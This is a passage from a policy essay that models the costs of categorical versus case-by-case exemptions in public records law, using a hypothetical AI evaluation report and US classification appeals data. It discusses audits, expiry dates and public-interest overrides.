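If reviewers examine each record, the average cost has three parts, which are the harm from hazardous records they release, the value of harmless records they withhold, and the cost of the review:

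paH + (1 − p)bB + c

The categorical exemption is cheaper when the first cost is lower than the second. Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

p > ((1 − b)B − c) / (aH + (1 − b)B)

With the example values, the threshold is 6 divided by 27, or about 22%. If more than 22% of the records in a class are hazardous, withholding them all is better than reviewing them. If H is 100,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold falls to 6 divided by 2,007, or about 0.3%. The reviewers make mistakes at the same rate, but each mistake does much more harm, so review is better only when almost every record is harmless.

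A department could also release the whole class without review, at an average loss of pH. With H at 1,000, this gives the lowest loss if fewer than about 0.4% of the records are hazardous, so review is worthwhile only between 0.4% and 22%. With H at 100,000, unreviewed release makes sense only if fewer than about one record in 25,000 is hazardous.

Making review cheaper changes the thresholds less than reducing wrongful releases does. If review cost nothing, the 22% threshold would rise only to 26%, whereas halving the reviewers' rate of wrongful release would raise it to 35%. AI tools are already making some review cheaper. By June 2024 the US State Department had put 450,000 diplomatic cables through an AI-assisted process, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). If such a tool were used on hazardous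 AI transcripts, the dangerous information it missed would matter more than the savings.

Delay also weakens the case for review, because information about a decision is less valuable once people can no longer influence that decision. If a harmless record loses half its value by the time reviewers release it, the 22% threshold falls to about 11%. If it loses more than six-sevenths of its value, review does more harm than good even when nothing in the class is hazardous.

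### Sorting the 40-page report

Suppose each page of the imaginary evaluation report is a record. The 12 pages of transcripts and the 5 pages on unfixed weaknesses in the safeguards are hazardous, and the other 23 are harmless. This ignores the transcripts in which the model refused to help. The hazardous share is 17 out of 40, or 42.5%, well above the 22% threshold.

| Approach | Cost if H is 1,000 | Cost if H is 100,000 |
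|---|---|---|
| Withhold all 40 pages | 230 | 230 |
| Review all 40 pages | 449 | 34,109 |
| Withhold the 17 hazardous pages as a class and review the other 23 | 92 | 92 |

If the department has to treat all the pages alike, it should withhold the report. But a class defined by content, such as hazardous transcripts and unfixed weaknesses, does less than half as much harm as a class defined by document type. The 42.5% is an average across two groups of pages, one nearly all dangerous and the other nearly all safe, so it describes neither group well. Apart from the work of sorting, dividing a class this way can't increase the harm, because the department could still withhold both groups if that did the least harm.

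The result depends on sorting the pages correctly. With H at 100,000, a 7% chance that one of the 23 "harmless" pages was hazardous would be enough to make withholding the whole report the better choice again. A careful official might well have that much doubt about 14 pages of test methods.

The first 6 pages are worth more to the public than an average page, so there is less reason to withhold them. If B is 100 for the pages that explain why officials approved the model, the threshold rises from 0.3% to 3.3% when H is 100,000, and it is 77% when H is 1,000.

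Kaplow separates whether a law's content is set in advance from how detailed that content is, two questions that people often merge. A legislature can define both "evaluation reports" and "unfixed ways past a model's safeguards" as categories in advance. The second is harder to write and apply, but most objections to categorical exemptions are objections to crude ones. Testers could make a detailed category easier to apply by putting hazardous material in a separate annex when they write the report.

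### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that officials try to minimise the loss to everyone. But an official who releases something dangerous may lose a job, while one who withholds something harmless may never hear about it. If an official counts only a tenth of the public's loss, B is effectively 1, and the top of the fraction becomes negative. Withholding the whole class then looks best to that official even if almost none of it is hazardous.

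Switching to a case-by-case exemption doesn't solve this problem, because the same official reviews the records. If self-interest led reviewers to withhold 90% of harmless records, review would be no better than withholding everything, even in a class with no hazardous records. Distrust of officials is therefore a stronger argument for outside checks than for case-by-case exemptions.

Classes also tend to grow. Suppose a legislature exempts a class of 100 records, half of them hazardous, and officials later add 400 harmless ones. The hazardous share falls to 10%, so with H at 1,000 the exemption no longer passes the test that justified it, but nothing requires anyone to apply the test again. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a possible example. In July the Pentagon asked Congress for authority to withhold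 "controlled unclassified information". ISOO traces that label partly to an effort to improve information-sharing between agencies after the 2001 attacks. The proposal would let officials refuse public requests on the basis of a label that began as a way to standardise how agencies handle sensitive material.

The formula also omits the harm done by withholding a hazardous record. People near a fuel store or a weak dam, for example, may need information that would also help a saboteur. H should be the harm from release minus the harm that release would prevent. If release would prevent more harm than it causes, the record belongs with those whose release does good. Secrecy also costs money. infoDOCKET (2018) reports an official estimate of more than $18.39 billion a year for the whole US classification system, which covers far more than deciding what to release.

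The most serious weakness is that nobody knows H. For a transcript about pathogens, H depends on the small chance that a reader uses the answer in an attack, how much the answer helps compared with other sources, and how many people the attack hurts. Two officials who agreed on everything except whether H was 1,000 or 100,000 would disagree about review for any class in which between 0.3% and 22% of the records were hazardous. The formula can't settle that dispute and is more useful for finding measures that help under either estimate, such as sorting by content and making reviewers more accurate.

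### How often do officials withhold too much?

The best-known estimates of over-classification come from officials inside the system. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information was over-classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought three-quarters of the classified material he read for the inquiry should not have been classified. Both had seen a great deal of secret material and had no obvious reason to exaggerate, but their estimates are impressions that were not based on random samples.

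Appeals provide more concrete data. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) reviews documents that agencies have refused to declassify. The table combines figures from Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017), a 2019 ISCAP presentation and ISOO's annual report.

| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Refusal upheld | At least partly overruled |
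|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to fiscal year 2015 | Over 2,400 | 694 | Over 1,100 | About 600 | About 75% |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 | 77% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 | 53% |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 79% |

Unredacted is the blog of the National Security Archive, which files many appeals and campaigns against over-classification. The blog's long-run figure is still close to the government's figures for 2018 and 2024.

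These rates cover only appealed documents, so they don't show that agencies wrongly classify three-quarters of their secrets. People appeal when they expect to win, and LLRX's *Unlocking History* found that a core group of researchers and historians had filed most of the appeals. These experienced requesters probably choose their documents well. Many of the documents are also decades old. An official who classified a paper on Laos in 1961 may have been right at the time, even though the panel was right to release it in 2024. A partial release may also add only a few words.

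There is some bias in the other direction, because the panel's members come mostly from the departments that classify information. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) pointed to a group of cases in which the panel had overruled its own member agencies. If officials who share an agency's outlook often disagree with its decisions, the agency's first review was probably not very careful.

Inspections avoid the bias of appeals, but the error rates they produce are not rates of over-classification. ISOO's inspectors examined 161 classified documents in the 2024 fiscal year and found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, most commonly a missing list of sources. ISOO also checked nine of the guides that tell officials what to classify and found some deficiency in eight. At one agency, none of the employees the inspectors interviewed used the guide or knew it existed.

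No one knows how large the problem is. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) notes that the last government-wide counts of classification decisions are for 2017. ISOO stopped publishing totals because the agencies' figures were so poor.

Courts overrule agencies much less often than the appeals panel does. The legal scholar Paul Verkuil found that federal trial judges reversed agencies in about 10% of the records cases they decided in the 1990s, although the Freedom of Information Act requires judges to decide these cases afresh. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because court cases cover every exemption and agencies often release disputed records before a judge rules, which doesn't count as a reversal. But part of the gap is probably because panel members can read the documents and understand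 the subject, while judges usually rely on the agency's description.

British cases show that requesters can win the release of information covered by a class exemption if the law includes a public interest test. In 2005 the government refused to release reviews of its identity-card programme, relying partly on section 35, the class exemption for policy-making. It published them in 2009, after two tribunal decisions and a High Court ruling. In 2012 a tribunal ordered the release of a register of risks from a reorganisation of the National Health Service, but the health secretary vetoed the order. Requesters fought these cases because the subjects were important, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary uses of section 35.

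Section 23, which covers the security bodies, produces even less evidence of errors. It has no harm test, so the ICO's decisions can't be used to count the harmless documents it covers. Purely categorical exemptions generally leave no record of what they withhold unnecessarily, so case-by-case systems look worse partly because someone has checked them for errors.

### Waiting for a decision

The appeals panel's backlog grew from 221 cases in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019 and has barely fallen since. In fiscal year 2024, the panel ruled on 14 appeals, closed 44 that requesters had withdrawn or that did not qualify, and received 34 new ones. At 14 rulings a year, it would need about 85 years to rule on the roughly 1,200 remaining appeals.

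The panel is only partly responsible for the delay. A bill before the U.S. Congress attributes it to a shortage of dedicated staff and of equipment for secure communication. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) adds that more than half of the cases reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline for answering the requester. Under guidance from August 2026, the panel will identify those cases and vote on whether to send them back, and ISCAP staff will check that the agencies respond. This could shorten the panel's queue, but requesters might still wait just as long.

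The same guidance tells staff to look for appeals that could set precedents, so that one ruling on a category of information can resolve several cases. Agencies must then add the precedent to their classification guides. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) discusses how a standard gradually becomes more like a rule as decisions accumulate and leave officials less to judge in each new case. A category built from decided cases has an advantage over one that a legislature invents, because someone has already read some of the documents in it.

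On 31 August 2026 the panel released 38 documents from the files of an assistant to J. Edgar Hoover, the former FBI director, in an appeal dating from 2008, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)* (2026). Historians can still use documents released after 18 years, but developers now replace their AI models several times a year, so a member of Parliament who wants to know whether ministers were right to approve a model cannot wait even 18 months. For AI evaluation reports, the delay in case-by-case review may reduce accountability more than its errors do.

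### Comparing the remedies

Five changes could reduce these errors and delays. Lawmakers could add any of them to either kind of exemption.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow classes defined by content | Fewer harmless pages fall inside the exemption | Someone has to find the boundary within each document |
| Expiry dates | Secrecy ends when the danger does | Some information stays dangerous indefinitely |
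| Published counts of withholdings | Outsiders can see how heavily officials use an exemption | A count doesn't show whether the decisions were right |
| An independent reader of the full text | Someone without the holder's motives can catch both kinds of mistake | The reader needs staff, access and permission to publish |
| A public interest override | Unusually valuable records can come out of a class | The decision can be slow, and politicians may block it |

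Adding an independent reader changes the calculation most. Suppose a second reader catches nine out of ten hazardous records that the first reviewer would have released, and doubles the cost of review. With H at 100,000, the threshold hazardous share below which review is worthwhile rises from 0.3% to 2.4%. There is no gain if the second reader simply trusts the first reviewer's judgment.

An independent reader could also supply the missing measurements by checking a random sample of withheld pages. If the reader examined 200 pages and judged 60 of them harmless, the true share of harmless pages among all those withheld would probably be between 24% and 36%, assuming the reader's judgement was sound. Appeals and lawsuits cannot produce such an estimate because requesters choose which cases to bring. The reader would only need to publish the percentage, which would not help an attacker.

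Counts are more useful alongside an audit of this kind. If a department reported withholding 5,000 pages under a class, and the audit found that 30% were harmless, a legislature would know that about 1,500 pages were withheld for no good reason. Harper proposes mandatory annual audits, financial penalties for leaders of agencies that habitually over-classify, rewards for employees who successfully challenge a classification, and a requirement that agencies spend an amount equal to 10% of their classification costs on declassification. The audits should come first, because penalties without reliable figures would mostly punish agencies that kept honest records.

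Expiry dates work well when danger fades at a predictable rate, as it does for many software flaws. Governments tend to add exceptions for everything else. The 25-year limit in the US order on classification has exceptions, and in August ISOO (2026) listed the agencies with exemptions at the 25-, 50- and 75-year marks. This year the panel upheld the secrecy of a 1963 telegram because it concerned human intelligence. That decision may well have been right, but if officials can extend an expiry date, reaching it leads to another review rather than guaranteed release.

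Some laws combine several of these remedies. According to the RTI Rating, Albania's records law requires a "clear and serious harm" to withhold a record and lets a higher public interest prevail. Its exemptions for administrative investigations and audits end when the investigation or audit does, and for some subjects officials cannot withhold facts, technical data or statistics. A rule like the last one would stop officials from withholding the imaginary report's headline results along with their private advice. It would need an exception for hazardous technical data, such as a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous.

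A public interest override deals with records whose value is far above the average for their class. It should operate only in favour of release, because a judge who can weigh the public interest in both directions can also withhold records that no exemption covers. Nucci describes a 1969 case in which a federal court let the Veterans Administration withhold hearing-aid test scores, though no exemption applied, because the court thought the scores would mislead people and disrupt the agency's programmes.

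For classified information in the United States, the override is mostly political. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) describes routes to declassification through Congress, the president and the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises on records of exceptional interest. In a law for the 2022 fiscal year, Congress directed the intelligence agencies to review information on the September 2001 attacks. More than four years later, in *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (2026), the board was still pressing for the review of two sets of the 9/11 Commission's records, including its summary of the president's daily intelligence briefings.

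Japan's law contains a narrower override that could work faster. Its exemption for company information does not apply to information that people need "to protect a person's life, health, livelihood, or property". An official applying it only has to decide whether the information would help protect somebody, rather than weigh every public interest. If a developer's letters on pages 38 to 40 showed that a model already on sale had given users dangerous medical advice, the department would have to release that information, even if it withheld the rest of the letters.
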